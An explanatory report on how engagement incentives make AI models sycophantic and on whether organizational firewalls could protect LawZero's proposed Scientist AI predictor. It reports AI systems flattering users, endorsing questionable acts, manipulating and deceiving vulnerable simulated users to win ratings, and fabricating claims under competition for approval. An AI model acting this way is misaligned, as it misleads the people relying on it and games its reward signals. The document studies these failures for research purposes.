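# Organizational firewalls between a truth-seeking predictor and product engagement incentives

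## What would a firewall protect a truth-seeking predictor from?

In AI research, a predictor is a system that takes a statement and outputs only the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor outputs 0.05. LawZero is a nonprofit research organization in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to build such a system.

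Most AI companies sell chatbots, and they earn more when people enjoy the conversations and come back. This gives them a reason to make their systems agreeable, and an agreeable system is a poor judge of what is true. An organizational firewall is a rule or structure that stops people with a commercial stake from shaping a predictor's answers. It can be nonprofit status, a charter, a trust, or strict separation between the research and product groups. Whether any of these works depends partly on law and management and partly on how AI systems learn.

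### How a predictor differs from a chatbot

Chatbots run on large language models. Developers first train the model to continue pieces of human text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) name the two driving forces of this learning as predicting how a truncated text continues and providing "answers that human labelers will like". Neither rewards truth directly. True answers often do well on both, because people write down many true things and generally like correct information. But a language model's probabilities measure how likely a word is to come next, so a falsehood that many people repeat can get a high probability.

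Scientist AI, LawZero's proposed predictor, would learn from similar text but with facts labeled separately from claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this step contextualization. Direct measurements, executed computations and proved theorems enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that someone claimed X, with the source and date. If an article predicts that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035, the dataset records that the article made the prediction and leaves open whether it is true. During training, the system has to explain why each record exists. "X is true" is one possible explanation, but the source may also have been mistaken or trying to sell something. The system then estimates the probability of X given all the records. Separate code decides whether to release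 the estimate, and a guardrail blocks it if the predicted probability of harm is too high. Interviewing Bengio in April 2026, Robert Wiblin compared such a system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

All this is still a proposal, and Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve without supplying a finished algorithm for it. They use the word "honest" in a narrow sense: the predictor's outputs depend on its data, starting assumptions and type of model, and never on what anyone would gain from the answer. An honest predictor can therefore be wrong if the data are thin or the assumptions are bad. Bengio and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that whoever assembles the data and starting assumptions does so neutrally. A firewall could help protect that neutrality from engagement incentives, even if the predictor itself has no tendency to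 please users.

### A true answer and a welcome one

Suppose a woman who has just signed the lease on a café asks whether it will still be open in five years, and the evidence (the street, the rent, the fate of similar cafés) supports a 40% chance. Until the five years are up, an answer can be true only in the sense that it matches the evidence, so the true answer is 40%. The answer she would welcome is nearer 80%, perhaps with some praise for the menu.

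Nobody can check a 40% forecast against a single café, which will either close or not. Calibration, how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen, can only be measured over many predictions. About 40% of the statements to which a calibrated predictor assigns 40% turn out true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. A system that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

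Forecasters therefore also use the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the real chance is q, a forecaster who reports p can expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is zero only when the forecaster reports q, so shading an answer in either direction can't improve the expected score. For the café, where q is 40%, an answer of 40% has an expected score of 0.24 and an answer of 80% has an expected score of 0.40. The owner could not detect this 0.16 penalty for flattery from the conversation.

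Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the asker wants or believes without evidence for the shift. The estimate should rise if the owner mentions that the office next door has signed a two-year catering contract, but it should hardly move if she mentions only that she has a very good feeling about the place.

AI systems can already forecast respectably when developers score them on it. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave agents built on eight models 287 questions, all open on 1 July 2026, and measured accuracy and calibration separately. The leading agents matched the market consensus on the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, a prediction market. But there is plenty of room for improvement, since even the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of someone who answers 50% to every question.

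Comparable figures for chatbots are hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, and they cite it as evidence that training on human feedback damages calibration even when accuracy improves.

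### Where the pressure comes from

An approval signal is any measure of whether users like an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers shown side by side, or a return visit the next day. An engagement incentive is the developer's gain from users who come more often, stay longer or keep paying, which gives the developer a reason to care about approval signals. A university could collect ratings without any financial stake in them, and even a company with a large stake could decline to train on them. The problem arises when a company trains on approval signals because of the incentive. The best-known case is an over-flattering update to the GPT-4o model that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

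In one study, users gave lower ratings to a model instructed to put accuracy before agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under several sets of standing instructions. About 400 people discussed policy questions with the model or got its comments on their emails. In a separate benchmark that repeatedly challenged the model's answers, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, against 59.6% for the model with no special instructions. But participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. Its manner may explain some of this, although its instructions did call for respect. The versions instructed to flatter were rated no better than the uninstructed model, perhaps because that model was already agreeable enough.

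Other experiments did find that users reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the model behind them more. In one test from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Choosing a chatbot in an experiment is very different from paying for a subscription, but a product team would notice the preference.

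Approval is probably not the whole cause of sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) inserted false claims into factual questions and varied their apparent source. Four frontier models followed a claim from an apparently credible outside source far more often than the same claim presented as the user's own belief. The user's belief also had about the same effect when the researchers told the models that only a private grader, and never the user, would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models are revising their answers in light of new information, which is generally useful, but giving too much weight to bare assertion. Their experiment leaves open whether training on approval instilled this habit, since a trained habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer. Either way, an agreeable answer does not prove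 that the sales department influenced the model, and a lab may still produce a sycophantic model even if it has no sales department.

### Three kinds of firewall

The most visible firewalls are ownership and legal form. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay profits to. A trust puts shares or voting rights in the hands of trustees who must serve a stated purpose. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. LawZero, for example, presented its nonprofit status at launch as insulation from market and government pressures (LawZero, 2025).

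Written promises, such as charters, published policies and public commitments, are a looser kind of firewall, and their force depends on who can enforce them. In December 2025 a group of US state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter users and feed their delusions. They asked each company to commit by mid-January to a list of safeguards, beginning with policies on sycophantic outputs. As Gizmodo pointed out, such letters have no legal force, though they can strengthen a later lawsuit by showing that a company was warned.

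Internal separation divides the organization, with different teams, data and decision rights on each side. For example, the people who train the predictor do not see retention figures, and the people with retention targets have no vote on which version ships. The attorneys general asked for something close to this when they told the companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". The same wording had appeared a month earlier in a list of proposals from Georgetown Law (2025). Georgetown Law also proposed that executive pay should not reward sycophantic design that boosts retention at the expense of safety. It acknowledged that firms are unlikely to adopt its proposals unprompted, because the proposals may conflict with how firms make money.

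An organization can have all of these firewalls at once. For example, a nonprofit may publish a charter and also separate its researchers from its product managers. An outsider then needs to know which of them has any effect.

### Three tests

Comparing cases as different as a Montreal nonprofit and a social media company requires common tests. One test is whether the legal form has survived, meaning that the nonprofit is still a nonprofit or the trust still holds the votes it started with. Public filings are often enough to determine this.

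A harder test is whether anyone acted on the commitment when doing so meant less money or slower growth. A commitment that has never delayed a launch may be strong, or it may never have been tested. To tell these cases apart, Georgetown Law proposes asking how often safety reviews overrode monetization priorities in the past year, which revenue objectives the company adjusted to make a model safer, and who is responsible for each side of that decision.

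The remaining test is whether the model's answers stayed free of the pressure. Testers can ask the same question twice with the same evidence, once neutrally and once with the asker's hopes included. Any gap between the two answers is suspect, even when the second is more accurate. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy against the probability that the evidence supports, found that when a model reacted too little to evidence, social pressure usually pushed its estimate closer to the right figure by accident. For example, an overly pessimistic model might put the café's chances at 25%, and the owner's enthusiasm might raise that to the correct 40%. The same enthusiasm from an owner whose café really has a 25% chance would push the estimate too high.

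A predictor can also seem independent when it is only stubborn. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, although the suggestion was correct in half of the test questions. A predictor should ignore the café owner's good feeling but still take her catering contract into account.

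Even if a developer's legal form survives, it is a poor guide to how its models will answer. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, made both of the same two models, yet their deference to users differs almost fourfold. Naveed and Fain changed only one model's instructions, and its agreement with users' stated views ranged from 54.8% to 89.5% on one benchmark. Bylaws determine who appoints the directors and where the profits go, but answers depend on things such as who rated the training examples, which trained version the developers kept, and what the instructions prioritize. A nonprofit's staff can get all of these wrong, and they may also want happy users, if only to show donors that people find the system useful. A shareholder-owned firm whose customers pay for accurate forecasts would have a commercial reason to keep flattery out.

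Legal form has a slower effect, by influencing who has the right to change those choices and who will be pressuring them when they do. The usual worry is mission drift, a gradual move away from an organization's founding purpose, often without a formal decision to abandon it. According to The Decoder, Bengio told the *Financial Times* that he doubts commercial rivals like OpenAI will stay true to their original mission.

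## How do product metrics make a model agreeable?

Commercial pressure can affect a model's answers only through what engineers or managers do. They choose which scores training raises and what evidence to use when deciding whether to release a new version. In April 2025, OpenAI made mistakes in both choices in a single update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem that OpenAI published a week after the launch, and from journalists who later interviewed its staff.

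### How the thumbs-up entered training

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately, combine the promising ones and evaluate the result. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. During reinforcement learning, it then writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI tries to score whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), and whether users like them.

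The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. This was a sensible addition, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Changes to memory and data freshness may also have contributed.

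OpenAI has not published the weights, but a made-up case shows how adding one signal can weaken another. Suppose the model drafts two answers for the café owner, an honest 40% and a flattering 80%. The primary signal scores the honest draft 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. A signal that predicts thumbs ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the honest draft leads by 0.2(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.2 − 0.5w. Once w exceeds 40%, training makes the flattering draft more likely, although nobody has changed the primary signal or asked for flattery.

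The weights may be only part of the explanation. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one, and that the thumbs signal probably proved too easy to exploit. He also wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since people click thumbs-down out of frustration but the positive clicks may come from an unusual subset of users and moods. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who hadn't asked for the café forecast would have less reason to prefer 80%.

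Besides clicks, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a signal distilled from users' choices between two answers, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT offered this comparison millions of times a day, and staff called the technique LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that relied on it heavily showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, despite warnings from some colleagues that overuse could make the model unsafe. The April update therefore looks more like an existing practice taken too far than an isolated accident.

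### The decision to release

OpenAI could still have caught the error before launch. It ran offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand, which the company calls a "vibe check". In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their usage patterns.

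The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the model. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had instructed models to avoid it in the Model Spec. Some of the hand-testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. By its own account, OpenAI trusted the metrics over a few subjective impressions and released the update, a decision it now says was "the wrong call".

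The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. It reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and gave those to some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were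 more likely to come back to it daily.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether staff had raised HH's sycophancy before launch. OpenAI wrote that its hand-testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal launch review, but outsiders can't confirm that. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025), written by former US consumer-protection and antitrust technologists, still included questions about who had approved the release, which thresholds applied and how the update had scored on them.

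The rollback also left hundreds of millions of people with a model that still flattered them, though less absurdly. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was among "the last couple of" updates its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that going back further would have meant giving up gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The training error and the release decision call for different remedies. A ban on approval signals in training would have kept users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of the reward, but managers could still have picked the most flattering candidate because users came back to it. A veto for the people who tested the models by hand would have stopped HH but left the faulty reward in place for the next version. OpenAI's remedies mostly concerned the launch. It promised to test for sycophancy and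 to treat bad behavior as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop training on user feedback. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, citing the Journal's account of a staff memo, reports that by December 2025 Altman wanted "better use of user signals".

Lambert thinks OpenAI did not make the model flattering on purpose, though he heard that suspicion from well-respected members of the AI community. People who train model behavior at the leading labs told him that user retention was nowhere near the top of their concerns. The product team clearly did watch retention, but the two reports are compatible. Trainers may have sincerely pursued what users liked, while the people choosing a version took return visits as a sign of quality. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure to the Times by saying that returning users show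 the product is useful. If that is what happened, a firewall designed to restrain greedy executives would not have helped, because greed was not the cause.

### What people reward

Years earlier, in 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had examined the comparisons between answers that developers use for training. They found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. They also assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that only volcanic activity forms mountains. According to Georgetown Law, a convincingly written sycophantic answer beat a correct one a non-negligible fraction of the time.

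Unlike those questions, most requests for personal advice have no single right answer. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford studied such requests in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in final form in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes, and 6,560 statements describing questionable acts. Among the answers that took a clear position, they measured the share that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

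On the general requests, human advisers endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because Cheng and colleagues had selected only posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster. The models endorsed the questionable acts, which included superimposing a former supervisor's signature on some work, 47% of the time. These rates exclude neutral and merely implicit answers, which made up most of the answers to the general requests. But according to the 2025 preprint, models still endorsed users far more than humans did when the researchers counted the omitted answers in various ways. The study tested models from early and mid-2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

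Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that sided with them or with the other person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Sycophantic replies made people rate themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They also made people less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

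Participants in the live chats gave higher ratings to the answers that had this effect on them, and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. A user who wants a fair answer can't single it out with a thumbs-up if flattery seems just as fair.

However, the live chats had no neutral model for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. The alternative to flattery was a model that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 13% therefore combines the appeal of praise with the unpleasantness of being criticized. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, which did include an uninstructed model, extra flattery did not raise ratings, and instructions to put accuracy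 first lowered them. Overall, the evidence that people give lower ratings for disagreement is stronger than the evidence that they give higher ratings for extra flattery. Lower ratings for disagreement would be enough to cause trouble for a developer whose model is already agreeable, since making it franker would lower its scores.

### Training for customers, votes and likes

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested what training on user approval does to a model, using simulated users who rated their conversations. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to target them and behave properly with everyone else. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss this. Adding safety training or a second model as a filter helped in some settings, but in others it produced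 subtler manipulation.

El and Zou (2025) added competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The simplest training method trains the model to write more like the version the majority preferred. A variant, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of the two versions.

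The trained models won more often, but not by much. After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56% of contests. Real people preferred the trained pitches at about the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the texts for problems. The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem before training and after text feedback.

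| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

All but one of the rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case included a "soft and flexible silicone material" that is not in the product description. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. These fabrications make a text more specific or dramatic, so a reader choosing quickly between two texts would probably prefer the one that contains them.

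The headline percentages need careful reading. The best-known, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Under the same training, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four more misleading pitches among 1,024. Two of the abstract's three pairings of a gain with a harm also take the two figures from different training runs. For example, the 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama's simpler training, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from its text-feedback training.

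The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by traits such as age and income instead of by a life story, populism still increased by 19% on average and misrepresentation by 18%. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. Competing for approval therefore moves a model toward whatever its judges prefer, which does not always make it less honest. These judges could not check product claims, such as whether the case was really silicone.

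The paper also describes a small firewall. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, the service rejected the job because the data concerned elections. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

### What happens to the probabilities

Chatbot experiments like these measure endorsements and false claims, but rarely measure probabilities. The best-known evidence on probabilities is older and comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI tested the model on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, the whole stage of adjustment that follows learning from text. Before post-training, the model's confidence in an answer differed from its success rate by 0.007 on average. Afterward the gap was 0.074, about ten times as large.

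The reason may be that text prediction and reinforcement learning have different mathematical objectives. A model trained to continue text has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies. Reinforcement learning lacks this property because it rewards whichever answer scores best. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal trained probability of an answer y is then proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where p₀ is the original probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

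Suppose the original model puts 60% on answer A and 40% on answer B for a kind of question where A is right 60% of the time. If A's reward exceeds B's by 2β, training multiplies the odds of 1.5 to 1 by e², or about 7.4. The model's confidence in A rises to 92%, though A is still right only 60% of the time. This overconfidence worsens its average Brier score by about 0.10.

This calculation doesn't depend on flattery, since the rewards could come from an impartial examiner who prefers A because it is usually correct. A laboratory with no customers could therefore ruin its model's calibration by rewarding the most likely answer, and no charter or trust would prevent it. The technical remedy is to have the model state a probability and to reward it with a score, such as the Brier score, under which exaggeration lowers its expected reward. Engagement incentives can make the problem worse by making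 confident answers more popular, but the GPT-4 figures can't be used to separate that effect from the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the gap persists in current models, because the recent public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined include no calibration scores.

### Do users punish flattery in the end?

A company that sells bad advice should eventually lose customers, and if so, engagement and accuracy would align over time. The GPT-4o episode offers some support for this view. A/B testers liked the GPT-4o update HH, but within a weekend many of OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. The chatbot even saw potential in one user's plan for a café that would serve soggy cereal. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's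 use of ChatGPT changes over time. HH might have failed a longer test.

But HH's flattery was clumsy, and the subtler GG stayed in use. Georgetown Law reports a warning from AI experts that more skillful sycophancy will be harder to detect, and users can hardly object to flattery they don't notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, with less validation and more resistance to delusional thinking, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. These users had spent months with the more agreeable version and wanted it back.

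Frequent use is also a poor sign that a chatbot is serving its users well. Before the April update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month of daily use. The people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that the chatbot harmed them, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots more.

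Researchers lack a long-term comparison of an agreeable model and a candid one, with the same kinds of users, that tracks both trust and the quality of decisions. Cheng and colleagues measured people's reactions after a single interaction and asked whether they would come back, but did not observe whether they did. OpenAI measured actual return visits in its A/B tests, but HH differed from other versions in many ways, and the company has published no figures.

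How much product metrics reward agreeableness probably depends heavily on how soon people discover a mistake. A programmer finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, so praising broken code is a poor way to keep a programmer subscribed. El and Zou similarly note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication, which might reduce the harm their work describes. But the café owner has no such check on her forecast, and someone whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel may never find out what a fairer answer would have done. Commercial incentives therefore favor accuracy most when customers can check the answers themselves and so have the least need for an independent predictor.

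### From chatbots to predictors

All the models in these experiments write prose, so they can please users through what they praise, mention or leave out. A predictor that outputs only a number has fewer ways to please. None of the experiments trained such a predictor on approval, so nobody knows whether it would learn to raise a 40% forecast toward 80%, by how much, or whether users would rate numbers the way they rate conversation. An inflated number might be easier to catch than flattering prose, because testers can compare many forecasts with what happened. It could also be harder to catch in any single case, because it has no gushing tone to make a tester suspicious.

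There is a larger gap between the evidence and LawZero's proposal, because Williams and colleagues, El and Zou, and OpenAI's engineers all put an approval signal into training, and LawZero intends to leave it out. Their results describe the danger LawZero hopes to avoid but provide no estimate of what would remain. The A/B test is the part of the GPT-4o case that applies most easily to LawZero's proposal, because a company could offer customers two versions of a predictor and keep the one they returned to more often, without training on a thumbs-up.

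## Can commercial pressure reach a predictor that is never trained on approval?

LawZero's training rules would forbid a company from offering customers two versions of a predictor and keeping the more popular one. Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its deployed answers. This requirement covers both rewards during training and the choice between finished versions, so it would have ruled out both mistakes behind the GPT-4o update. However, people would still make several other decisions, and most of them might matter to a sales department.

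### The rules for training and release

Training starts from a fixed dataset and a prior, meaning the probabilities that the developers assign before the system sees any data. Together these determine the right answer to every question. For a statement y in a context x, that answer is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

where P₀ is the prior and D is the dataset. The training objective measures how far the predictor's answers are from these values, and it reaches zero only when all of them match. Users' feelings about an answer appear nowhere in the formula.

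Developers must also choose between checkpoints, the versions they save during training, using only measurements on the fixed dataset. They may not pick the version whose forecasts came true after release, because a predictor that can influence events can score well by making its own forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Similarly, a 10% forecast for the café could frighten off its bank, which would close the café and make the forecast look accurate.

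The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks, and sometimes more than one answer would be correct once published. If a bank lends only when the forecast is above 50%, for example, forecasts of 30% and 70% might both prove right. Separate code has to choose between them, and Bengio and colleagues require "explicit, audited criteria" for this and every other release decision. Their examples include calibration on the dataset, fixed sets of test questions and the predictor's own estimates of harm, but they don't say that the list is complete. A company that wrote "prefer the forecast customers like" into its release code and showed it to an auditor would arguably comply with the wording of this rule, though hardly with its purpose.

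Consequence-invariance also has a mathematical version. It concerns two futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, such as heads and tails on a coin that someone will toss next year. Training is consequence-invariant if swapping these futures everywhere, including in the predictor's answers, leaves every update exactly as likely as before. Training that rewarded the predictor for bringing about heads would fail, because after the swap it would have to reward tails. Bengio and colleagues admit that this requirement is strong and hard to verify from a system's answers. They have also not fully worked out how it relates to the plain-language ban.

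The swaps only involve futures that the prior already treats as equal, so this kind of neutrality is only as good as the prior. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal answers pass the test, but their proof also holds for a slanted prior, so a predictor that perfectly reproduced such a prior would pass too.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The paper's main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. In an invented example, if the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by ten, the chance would be at most one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues say that neither the share nor the factor can be computed directly in practice.

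They expect the share to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. Adding a few points to every welcome forecast is a much simpler pattern and may not count as a harm at all, so the limit offers little protection against flattery. That protection comes from the accuracy target and the ban on selecting for consequences.

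Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by thin data, deliberate misuse, and systems in which several predictors interact. They also exclude the case that matters most for a firewall, in which people might engineer the prior or the data collection so that even the ideal answers steer events in a harmful direction. They think data with this effect would be difficult to choose deliberately and very unlikely to arise by accident.

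That is a reasonable boundary for a proof about hidden goals that arise during training. But commercial pressure comes from people and can be much cruder than the attack in the paper. An attacker who wants one particular outcome must work out which records would produce it, while a company that only wants friendlier forecasts could collect more success stories.

### Where people still decide

At least seven decisions could let commercial pressure in, even if no approval signal ever enters training.

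| Decision | Who could apply pressure | What Bengio and colleagues require |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources enter the dataset | Data suppliers, commercial partners, budget holders | Labels separating facts from claims; they assume neutral collection |
| How to set the prior | Research managers | A broad, neutral prior, by assumption |
| Which checkpoint to keep | Product managers | No selection by consequences |
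| Which questions count in evaluation | Test writers, large customers | A minimum weight for safety questions |
| Where to set the guardrail's threshold | The operator or buyer | An explicit, audited rule, at whatever level people choose |
| How to word a probability | Interface designers, marketing staff | Audited criteria for choices between outputs; nothing specific on wording |
| Which project to fund next | Donors, governments, customers | Nothing |

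Commercial pressure could reach the predictor through its sources. Suppose a franchise association gives away its members' success stories, while records of closures cost money. The dataset would label each story as a claim from an interested party, so the system could discount it. Bengio and colleagues include the selection of records in their model of the world, so an ideal system could also infer that someone had filtered the stories. But it would need evidence of the filtering, and absent records provide very little. The system also accepts anything labeled as a fact, so if the association persuaded the developers to label its survival figures as direct measurements, the system would no longer discount them.

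Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favors shorter explanations of the data, which a sales team has no obvious way to influence. But small changes to the prior can matter. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence, so doubling the starting odds of survival would raise the café's forecast from 40% to 57%. More data usually weakens the effect of a prior, but evidence about a single new café stays limited for years.

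**Choosing checkpoints** is the only one of the seven decisions for which the paper explicitly bans commercial selection. A manager could still ask for new training runs until one produced friendlier forecasts, even if each run by itself obeyed the rules. Bengio and colleagues say in their introduction that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors, which would cover this, but their formal requirement mentions only a training process's objective, update rule and checkpoint-selection rule.

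Commercial interests can influence the predictor through the choice and weighting of questions. The training objective is a weighted average of errors over many questions. The weights would not affect a perfect predictor, but real training is imperfect and tends to leave errors where the weights are small. Developers must give safety questions some minimum weight and can distribute much of the rest as they like. A company that sells food supplements through its app might leave out questions about whether supplements work. It could then follow the rules by choosing a checkpoint based on its score on a fixed set of questions, even though commercial interests had shaped that set.

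The guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, an increase of about 1.1 in log-odds. The guardrail would block the answer at a threshold of 1 but release it at 1.5. Bengio and colleagues also warn that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk.

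People also decide what counts as harm. If a company listed "the customer cancels her subscription" as a harm, the guardrail would withhold discouraging forecasts. Café owners would then hear mostly good news, even if every forecast released were honest. An auditor who read the criteria would spot this quickly, which is a good reason to write them down.

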